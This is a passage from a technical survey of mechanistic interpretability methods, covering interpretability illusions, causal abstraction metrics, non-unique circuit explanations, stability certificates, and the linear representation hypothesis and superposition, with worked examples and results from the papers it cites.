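Linear maps can also produce a misleading match, because a patch can change the network's output through a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and others showed this in 2023 for patches to a subspace (a chosen set of directions in a layer) and called it an interpretability illusion.

Take, as an example, a network with three units whose output is 2h₂ + h₃, where h₂ and h₃ are the activations of units 2 and 3. Unit 1 equals the input x but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is always 0, though changing it would change the output. Unit 3 also equals x and produces the entire output.

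| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with the sum of units 1 and 2 swapped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A rotation can use the sum and difference of units 1 and 2 as coordinates (up to scale). Swapping in the source's sum raises it from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference at 1, so units 1 and 2 become 3 and 2. The output then matches the source's answer, as it does for every pair of inputs. The direction therefore gets a perfect IIA, even though it combines a unit with no effect and one that is otherwise never active, and the unit that normally carries x keeps its old value.

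Sutter and colleagues also describe the reply by Wu and others (2024), who argued that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. In the example, the sum equals x on every real input, and setting it to 5 makes the output 5. The sum is therefore a cause if a cause is anything that changes the outcome when we set it, but it doesn't explain how the network gets its answer on ordinary inputs.

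The example also suggests testing an explanation by changing the parts of the network it leaves out. An explanation that uses only the sum implies that unit 3 doesn't affect the output. Raising unit 3 from 1 to 7 raises the output by 6, so the explanation is wrong about unit 3.

### Testing the tests

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built this kind of check into a new metric, the causal abstraction error:

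CAE = average over sampled interventions of D(explanation's result, system's translated result)

where D measures how far apart the two results are. Some of the interventions disturb variables that the explanation omits, which should have no effect if the explanation is right.

To find out which metrics can be trusted, they assembled ten simulated systems with known high-level explanations. One is a simulated gas explained by a simple gas law. Others include a model of predators and prey, a 1970s microprocessor simulated down to its transistors, and a transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. They built the alignment maps by hand, then damaged the explanations, maps or systems to create invalid versions. Of the more than thirty metrics they tried, those based on causal abstraction separated valid from invalid explanations best. Metrics based on matching outputs, sensitivity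 to inputs or information were much less reliable.

They also designed six small tests with errors that are hard to detect by observation alone. A metric passed if its scores for the valid and invalid versions differed significantly over 100 runs.

| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE, omitted variables left alone | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable that affects the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
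| Omits a backup path | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Gets an intermediate variable wrong but compensates later | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Claims that a variable passes on an effect when it does not | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Is wrong only for values that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Denies that a variable passes on an effect when it does | Missed | Detected | Detected |

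IIA can't detect the third error. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. If the source input is x = 2, the swap sets m to 4 in the system and 6 in the explanation, but z is 7 in both. The outputs match for any source input, and IIA compares only outputs. CAE instead sets m to the same number in both. If m is 6, z is 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation.

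The last two results for IIA are the opposite of what an ordinary interchange intervention should give. It should miss the fifth error, because it uses only values that some input produces, and detect the sixth, because swapping the variable changes the system's output but not the explanation's. The version of IIA in these tests seems to differ from the usual one, so its score of two out of six deserves less weight than the reasons for its first three failures.

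CAE needed about 30 sampled interventions to detect most of the invalid explanations reliably, but rare errors took more. The compiled transformer ranks the tokens in a sequence, and Méloux and colleagues used an explanation of it that was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. This is less likely in longer sequences, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length. In general, finding an error that affects a fraction p of cases takes on the order of 1/p interventions, regardless of the network's size.

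It is less clear how well CAE would work on trained language models. The only transformer in the benchmark came from a compiler rather than training. CAE disturbs the variables an explanation omits with random values, but only two of the main systems, a logic circuit and a gene network, have any such variables. An explanation of a language model usually omits nearly all of the model's units, and filling those with noise could disrupt the model so badly that even a good explanation would fail. A mild version of this problem appeared in the test with values that no input produces, where the disturbances raised the valid explanation's error and made the invalid one harder to pick out.

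CAE also takes the alignment map as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map can still pass, so using the metric still requires restricting the map.

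## When several explanations fit equally well

Many explanations can pass the same demanding test. If they contradict each other, the test gives no reason to believe one over another. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the available kind of evidence can determine a single value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations of networks.

The researcher specifies both the questions an explanation must answer and the kinds of explanation allowed, such as circuits or linear probes. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one allowed candidate has the lowest average error, ignoring differences the researcher declared irrelevant in advance, such as a rotation of a layer's axes. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions as well as the network, and if an explanation isn't identifiable, more data on the same questions won't make it so.

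Several explanations can fit equally well for two reasons. The first is underspecification, where the allowed explanations are so flexible that many of them fit the same data. This mostly affects probes and other predictive methods, and the remedy is to allow fewer explanations. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. This mostly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and the remedy is to run more tests, usually through more interventions.

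### Two sufficient pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of overdetermination. The input X is 0 or 1, here with equal probability. Units A and B both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A candidate circuit contains A, B, both or neither, and to run it, we fix the units outside it at 0. Each circuit therefore implies that intervening on a unit outside it has no effect. The table shows how often each circuit's output differs from the network's.

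| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| A only | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| B only | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, unit A alone, unit B alone, and the pair together all fit perfectly as circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so no criterion that treats them alike can break the tie.

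Interventions on single units do show which explanation is best. When A is set to 0, the network still outputs X because B carries it, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. When A is set to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts X. Only the circuit with both units predicts the output correctly in every case, so requiring the smallest circuit had ruled out the best explanation.

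If at least one allowed explanation is correct on every question, adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a large network, a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed the exclusive-or of two bits. They searched it in two ways:

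- **Circuit first.** They listed the subnetworks that compute the exclusive-or on their own, then looked for ways to assign each unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each.
- **Algorithm first.** They proposed two formulas for the exclusive-or and looked for units that matched the intermediate steps, using interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, and both formulas had at least one.

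Counting these alternatives can overstate how much they differ. In a second network of the same size, the algorithm-first search tried 56 formulas, and four matched. One is equivalent to "at least one, and not both", and another to "not (both or neither)". The unit that stands for "not both" in the first formula stands for "both" in the second, so the two differ only in which value counts as true. The location of "at least one" is more seriously ambiguous, because either of two other units can stand for it. Finding a perfect IIA for one of those units does not test what the other does.

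The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

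A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers, which were searched separately and had three units each. This network is still far smaller than a language model, where nobody can list all the candidate circuits.

### Alternative circuits in language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published in June 2026, studied a copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers made four versions of the task, each using tokens of a different frequency, and a fifth using a mixture. They ran the automated circuit search ACDC three times on each version. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits found on the same version shared an average of 38% of their combined connections, compared with 37% for circuits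 found on different versions.

These structural differences had little effect on performance. When the researchers took the connections common to all versions and added those found in only one, the largest model's accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that version and by 73 on the others. The same analysis did find separate mechanisms in small transformers trained to follow two different rules, so it can detect a real difference. The researchers concluded that the search picks from a set of interchangeable circuits. However, the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer tokens were 92% accurate on common ones, but circuits found with common tokens were only 72% accurate on rarer ones.

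Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small and the missing-name task in *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026). Mahale's concern was regulatory. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and two competent analysts should file compatible accounts. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only options from published implementations. Of the 15,840 resulting combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved.

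Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next, at 28%, to a few components in late layers. Using the same measure of success throughout reduced the disagreement to 59%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone still differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching size. The circuits therefore carry some information about the network, but an analyst's choices can change the conclusion.

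Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, by checking whether they got the same examples right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but some agreement is expected by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.015, so the circuits succeeded on almost unrelated sets of examples.

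The two studies define "interchangeable" somewhat differently. The Pythia circuits had similar accuracy across versions of the task, while Mahale required success on the same examples. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But their average accuracies were 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. These agreement rates are therefore weak evidence against Mahale's finding.

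Mahale's sample also includes many circuits that barely explain the behaviour. A third of them had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size got about 51% of examples right. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate. So two circuits can both do a task well but fail on different inputs. Whether they are interchangeable depends on whether the explanation has to account for those failures.

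In the experiment with two-step questions, Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 units. When the question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, patching made the small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", to "Scar". The smallest subset that changed the preference had four units in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

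In 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma, two subsets with no units in common could each change the preference. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence was lower, existing in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer's logit led by less than 4 and in 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data.

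The units' effects mostly added up, which suggests that separate subsets can change the answer without being separate algorithms. When the original answer has only a small lead, many combinations of units have enough total effect to overcome it. Any of these subsets can change the answer, but the experiment does not show that they play the same role in ordinary runs.

### Explanations as estimates

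*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state the questions it must answer, the alternatives they considered and the remaining error. They would repeat the analysis with different data, random seeds and settings to measure its uncertainty. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers would report them all. For the two-pathway network without interventions, they should report that either unit is sufficient and that the evidence does not favour one over the other.

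The recommendation also includes hypothesis tests against random baselines, which need not be fully random networks. Randomising only one block of layers tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have found a pattern in arbitrary labels. The tests can take little compute, because 20 random networks allow a p-value as low as 1/21 (about 0.048), just below the usual 5% threshold.

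Comparing explanations with a random baseline can rule out one that would fit almost anything, but it can't show which of two good explanations is better. All 75 Pythia circuits outperformed 100 random sets of the same number of connections, even though the circuits differed in structure. Yavuz's selected groups also changed answers that random groups never changed, and many contained separate subsets that worked equally well.

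A researcher can get a unique answer by considering only a few candidate explanations. Declaring the questions and the allowed explanations lets readers see that the answer is unique because of an assumption, but those choices may still be wrong.

### Certificates of stability

*Certified Circuits* offers a guarantee against one source of variation, the choice of examples used to find the circuit. The method works with any discovery algorithm:

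1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability d, independently of the others.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the examples that remain, and repeat both steps many times (1,000 in the experiments).
3. Include a component if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise, abstain, which leaves it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

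r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down

The formula follows from the probability dʳ that random deletion removes all r edited examples. In those runs the edits make no difference, so they can change a component's inclusion rate by at most 1 − dʳ. A component that started above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − dʳ) is at least ½. With the values used for images, d = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives r = 1. At the same τ, a guarantee against five edits requires deleting about 90% of the examples in each run.

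*Certified Circuits* states that the decision to include or exclude a component cannot change within this limit, but the formula guarantees only that a majority of runs for one choice will not become a majority for the other. Suppose the algorithm includes a component unless one particular example is present. Adding that example lowers the inclusion rate from 100% to 60%, which is still a majority, but the method would now abstain.

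Abstaining makes circuits smaller. On the missing-name task, the certified circuit for GPT-2 small kept 13% of the connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary circuit, and both were 100% accurate. The image results are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full network was 7% accurate and the certified circuits were 94% accurate. But each circuit was built for one class and tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always named its own class would score 100%. Circuits that outperform the network by this much also don't faithfully describe how the network handles those images.

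A certificate of stability also does not show that an explanation is unique. In the two-pathway network, an algorithm that always tries to remove B first will find B unnecessary and keep A. It will do so on almost any sample of inputs, so A will receive a certificate even though B would have worked equally well.

### Comparing interpretations up to equivalence

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing a single explanation. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets researchers test whether two networks work the same way without first explaining how either works.

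Their test makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then checks whether network 1's representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of network 2, where closeness means how well a linear map can turn one set into the other. It repeats the comparison from network 2's side. If s is the number of times in n rounds that a network is closer to its own variant, the score is

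1 − |s/n − 1|

If the interpretations are equivalent, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on six hand-written algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them, and each had 100 transformer implementations. Implementations of the same algorithm scored high. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm scored 0.01. On the missing-name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

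Models from one family share much of their training and design, which could make their representations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The test also uses a circuit to determine which components it can safely change, so an incomplete circuit could produce variants that work differently. Equivalence depends on which alignment maps are allowed. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that unrestricted maps would make almost any two algorithms for a task equivalent.

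### When the differences are harmless

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that explanations need not be unique if they are useful for prediction and control. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same experimental predictions. Similarly, the two exclusive-or formulas that differ only in which value counts as true predict the same result for every intervention on the units they share, once the labels are translated, so there is no practical reason to prefer one over the other.

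This is a good argument when the explanations make the same predictions, but most of the evidence in this section does not show that they do. The perfect circuits that Méloux and colleagues found had to match the network only on ordinary inputs. Similar accuracy on a copying task is also a much weaker condition than agreement about interventions. Researchers who call the differences harmless should therefore say which interventions they compared.

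The answer also depends on what the explanation is for. In the two-pathway network, setting either A or B to 1 switches the output on, so either one-unit circuit is an adequate guide for someone who wants to do that. But switching the output off requires setting both units to 0, and each one-unit circuit wrongly predicts that setting its own unit to 0 is enough.

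## Concepts as directions and the packing of many features

Linear probing, distributed alignment search and deleting a probe's direction all work best if a network encodes each feature along a direction in activation space. Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the term, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used it in 2025. Those papers use the name for several different claims.

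### Reading, changing and adding up

Let h be a layer's activation vector. The dot product w·h multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds up the results. Three versions of the hypothesis are common:

- A linear probe can read the feature, so w·h + b gives its value for some fixed w and b.
- Adding a vector can change the feature, so h + cv has a new value of this feature and the old values of the others.
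- The feature is one term of a sum, h = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₘaₘ, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction.

Suppose a layer has two units and stores two features:

h = x₁(1, 0) + x₂(1, 1) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂)

The writing directions of x₁ and x₂ are (1, 0) and (1, 1). To read x₁, a probe has to subtract the second unit from the first, so the reading direction for x₁ is (1, −1). The reading direction for x₂ is (0, 1).

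| Vector added to h | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the writing direction of feature 1 | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −1), the reading direction of feature 1 | +2 | −1 |

The probe reads x₁ perfectly, but adding its weights to the layer's activations changes both features. A reading direction has to avoid interference from the other features, so it can differ from the direction that changes only its own feature. The additive version also does not establish whether later layers respond to a feature.

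Lee and colleagues point out that the linear hypothesis is also ambiguous, because it can mean that networks encode all features linearly (the strong version) or only that they encode some linearly (the weak version). A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but no counterexample can refute the weak one. They therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, and whether the claim is that the feature can be read from the network or that the network uses it. The choice of feature can change the result. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

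### A probe that reads well and changes nothing

Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear probe to a numerical target, can make the gap between reading and changing much wider. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse the probe's weight on each principal direction. These are directions along which the activations vary without being correlated with one another. For a direction with variance σ², the weight is

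w = covariance with the target / (σ² + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0, and ridge regression has λ > 0.

A direction unrelated to the target still has some covariance with it by chance. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, this covariance is typically about σ/√n, so without the penalty the weight is about 1/(σ√n). With 8,000 examples, a direction with σ = 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with σ = 0.01 gets a weight of about 1. The probe can therefore point largely along directions in which the activations hardly vary. A penalty of λ = 10,000 reduces the second weight to about 0.0001.

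They tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B, a language model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions at each token position. For pairs of people born in different decades, they replaced the first person's activation along one direction with the second person's, and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the second person's birth decade.

| Direction | Reading error | Error after the swap | Angle to the alignment-search direction |
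|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The error is also 13.7 without any swap, so swapping along the direction that gave the most accurate reading made no difference. Because the swap gives the probe exactly the reading it would have for the second person, the unchanged error means that later layers do not rely on that reading.

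Testing the unpenalised probe on new people would have revealed part of the problem, because its reading error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out cases and still had almost no effect.

The ridge result is good evidence that the model uses a birth-year direction, although it removed only about half the error. It is weaker evidence for ridge regression as a method, because Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty using intervention results.

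### An inner product that connects reading and changing

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how reading and changing are related at a language model's last layer. There the model has a vector g(y) for every word y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(h·g(y)). Dividing two of these probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

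log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(g(queen) − g(king))

The difference between the two word vectors is therefore a reading direction for gender, meaning whether a word refers to a man or a woman. If the differences for "woman" and "man", "queen" and "king", and similar pairs are parallel, the same direction can be used to read gender for all of them.

Changing gender alone requires adding to the layer a vector whose dot product is positive with the direction that reads gender and zero with the direction that reads any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as French versus English. Park and colleagues find this vector by replacing the dot product with another inner product, uᵀMv, where the matrix M determines lengths and angles. They choose M so that the directions for concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is zero. If u reads gender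 and v reads language, then uᵀMv = 0, so adding Mu to the layer changes gender without changing language.

In the two-unit layer, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) maps the reading directions (1, −1) and (0, 1) to the writing directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), respectively.

For a real model, Park and colleagues set M to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This assumes that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value for one concept doesn't help us predict its value for another that can vary independently. The assumption leaves one free scale per dimension, and they set each scale to 1 because they had no principle for choosing it.

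For 26 of the 27 concepts tested in Llama-2-7B, the vector differences between the words in each pair lined up with a common direction more closely than differences between random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. After "Long live the", the most likely word was "king". Adding the male-to-female vector at a strength of 0.2 made it "queen", and at 0.3 "king" was no longer among the five most likely words. In the wider test, the vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" almost unchanged.

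The second result, that capitalisation is unchanged, is more informative because it tests whether the concepts are separate. The first result follows from algebra, since adding any vector at the last layer that has a positive dot product with g(queen) − g(king) raises the odds of "queen" relative to "king".

Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product. They later extended the approach to categories such as "animal" in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. But in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that such orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so near-orthogonality is weak evidence of learned structure.

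The theory also covers only the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

### When angles and lengths mean something

The writing directions in the two-unit layer are 45° apart. If we store h₁ − h₂ in the first unit instead of h₁ and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, the writing directions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90° apart. The network still computes the same function, so the function doesn't determine the angle between the directions.

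Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which transformations count as mere changes of description. (In mathematics, a group action is a set of such transformations together with their effects.) They compare three choices:

| Transformations that change only the description | What keeps its meaning |
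|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Straight lines, the dimensions of subspaces |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts | Also angles and cosines |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Also lengths and distances |

Reading and writing directions behave differently under these transformations. If h becomes Ah, a writing direction v becomes Av, but a reading direction w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep w·v the same. Software stores both as lists of the same length, and researchers often compare them by cosine or add a probe's weights to the activations. Both practices depend on a choice of geometry. So does ridge regression, because stretching the activations along one axis changes which weights count as large.

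The network's architecture limits the choice. An attention head computes a query vector for one position and a key vector for another, and their dot product determines how much attention the first position pays to the second. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 10, every dot product stays the same. But the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were 90° apart, become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are about 11° apart.

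Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different keys in two networks that compute the same function. Many models rotate their queries and keys to encode position. This rules out some transformations but still allows each pair of coordinates to be scaled by a different amount, so the problem remains.

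Rescaling queries and keys does not affect the residual stream. Angles there are more plausibly meaningful, because most transformers divide the residual stream vector by its overall size before each component uses it, so ordinary length plays a role in the computation.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, but point out that they describe only one set of weights. Anyone who wants to generalise from the angles has to check that they recur when the network is trained again.

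### Three features in two dimensions

The additive version allows a layer to store more features than it has dimensions, which is superposition. Take three vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart. The dot product of any two of them is −½. Let the layer store three features along these vectors and read each feature with its own vector:

| Active features | Readings | After replacing negative values with zero |
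|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, a ReLU removes all the interference. When two are active, each is recovered at only half its true strength, and when three are active, they cancel out completely.

Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and has strength 1 when active. The squared error is ½ when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so the average error is

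½ × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p²(1 + p)

The layer could instead store two features at right angles and drop the third. The best constant guess for the missing feature is p, which gives an average error of p(1 − p). Packing all three is better whenever p is below ⅓. At p = 0.01, packing gives an error about 65 times smaller.

The same reasoning applies to any number of rare, independent features. Dropping a feature adds about p to the loss, because the error occurs whenever that feature is active. Interference that a ReLU can remove adds nothing to the loss unless at least two features are active together, which happens with a probability proportional to p². Elhage and colleagues derive the general form by splitting the loss according to how many features are active. They also show that in a purely linear model, which has no ReLU, every nonzero dot product causes errors even when only one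 feature is active, and storing more features than dimensions never reduces the loss.

In one experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition", a small network had to store five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon.

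### How many features fit

A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly orthogonal vectors than exactly orthogonal ones. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active at once and every reading must be accurate to within ε.

The construction gives each feature a random vector of length 1 and uses the same vector for reading and writing. If every dot product between different vectors is smaller than ε/k, then k active features disturb a reading by less than ε in total. The dot product of two random vectors exceeds this limit with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k²). Since m features form about m²/2 pairs, a suitable set of vectors exists once d is larger than about 4(k²/ε²) ln m.

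For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees room for a million features with errors below ½, but only if at most four are active at once. The guarantee covers even the worst combination of features. In a typical combination, the interference partly cancels, leaving an error of about √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions, or 0.16 with 100 active features. But with a million features, more than a thousand readings would still be off by more than ½.

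Garg and colleagues proved that no linear method can do much better. With constants that depend on ε left out, the requirements are:

| How the features are read | Enough dimensions | Dimensions that any method of this kind needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | k² log m | (k² / log k) log(m/k) |
| By any method | k log(m/k) | |

The number of features, m, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, since squaring m only doubles log m. The number of dimensions required grows much faster with k, the number of features active at once. Doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear reading but only about doubles those that are enough for nonlinear reading. A layer can therefore store features as a sum and still have too few dimensions for linear probes to read them. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not remove this limit, so it also applies to a single unit in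 the next layer.

The lower bound comes from the matrix of dot products between all reading and writing directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the others close to 0, but its rank is at most d because the directions are d-dimensional vectors. If d is too small, some feature must receive interference of the same sign from at least k others, so it is read incorrectly when those k are active together.

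### Writing and reading at nearly right angles

Accurate reading requires each reading direction to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' writing directions. It does not require a feature's own two directions to be similar. Garg and colleagues show this by starting with nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a and b, and setting

writing direction of feature i = cᵢ + sa

reading direction of feature i = cᵢ + sb

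Because a and b are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every cᵢ, the added parts barely affect any reading. But with s = 3, the cosine between a feature's two directions is about 1/(1 + s²) = 0.1, an angle of 84°. The writing directions of two different features have a cosine of about 0.9, an angle of only 26°.

A large angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore does not prove that either is wrong. In the birth-year experiment, the evidence against the unpenalised probe was the failed swap, not the angle. Similarly, unrelated features can have similar writing directions.

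The unusual geometry requires longer vectors, about 3.2 long in this example. Garg and colleagues prove that if all reading and writing vectors have lengths of at most 1 and the errors are very small, then each feature's two directions must nearly coincide and different features must be nearly orthogonal.

### Features that occur together

The calculations so far treat interference as noise, which makes sense for independent features. If two features always occur together with the same strength x, a layer can represent both with the same vector of length √½. The readout for each feature is then ½x from the feature itself plus ½x of interference from the other, which add up to the correct value, x.

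Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found this kind of helpful interference in networks that processed word lists from Wikipedia passages. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words a passage contained, and the networks compressed and then reconstructed it. For example, "December" helped a network reconstruct "Christmas". Words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker ones when it had 800. Clear clusters returned at 800 dimensions when training penalised large weights. A network that filters out interference needs a vector of about length 1 for every word, while one that uses the correlations between words can work with much shorter vectors.

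Related features also cluster in language models, which is hard to explain if networks keep all features as far apart as possible. The capacity bounds do not rule out such clusters, because the bounds require accurate readings for every possible combination of k features, and real text contains only some of those combinations.

### Features that are not single directions

Several findings contradict the strong hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list recurrent networks (an older type that processes a sequence step by step) that encode a token's position in concentric layers. Language models also place days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. In another study in their survey, linear maps captured relations between words that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not between rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

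Some of these cases are compatible with at least one version. Sutter and colleagues cite a clarification by Olah and Jermyn (2024) that linearity requires features to add and scale, but doesn't require each feature to be one-dimensional. A layer could therefore add a point on a circle to its other features, and a broader form of the additive version would still hold.

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, tried to separate the two kinds of feature, those that lie along a ray from zero and those that lie on a circle around it. Strengthening a feature on a ray moves the activation further along the ray, while changing the value of a feature on a circle moves the activation at right angles to the line from zero. They therefore split each activation vector into a part along the directions of possible small changes and a part at right angles to those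 directions.

They tested this on a small network that added numbers modulo 53 using circles and reconstructed eight other numbers it stored linearly. Keeping only the first part preserved the reconstruction but reduced the addition to chance, while keeping only the second preserved the addition but badly damaged the reconstruction.

In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the interpretable content was in the first part, except in some tasks with known curved geometry. This supports a mixture made up mainly of linear features. However, the measure of interpretable content relied on a linear map from activations to words, which may miss information that the model encodes along a curve.

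## Concepts on circles and other curved shapes

A circle represents the days of the week better than a single direction does, because it places each day next to the days before and after it. Along a single direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday.

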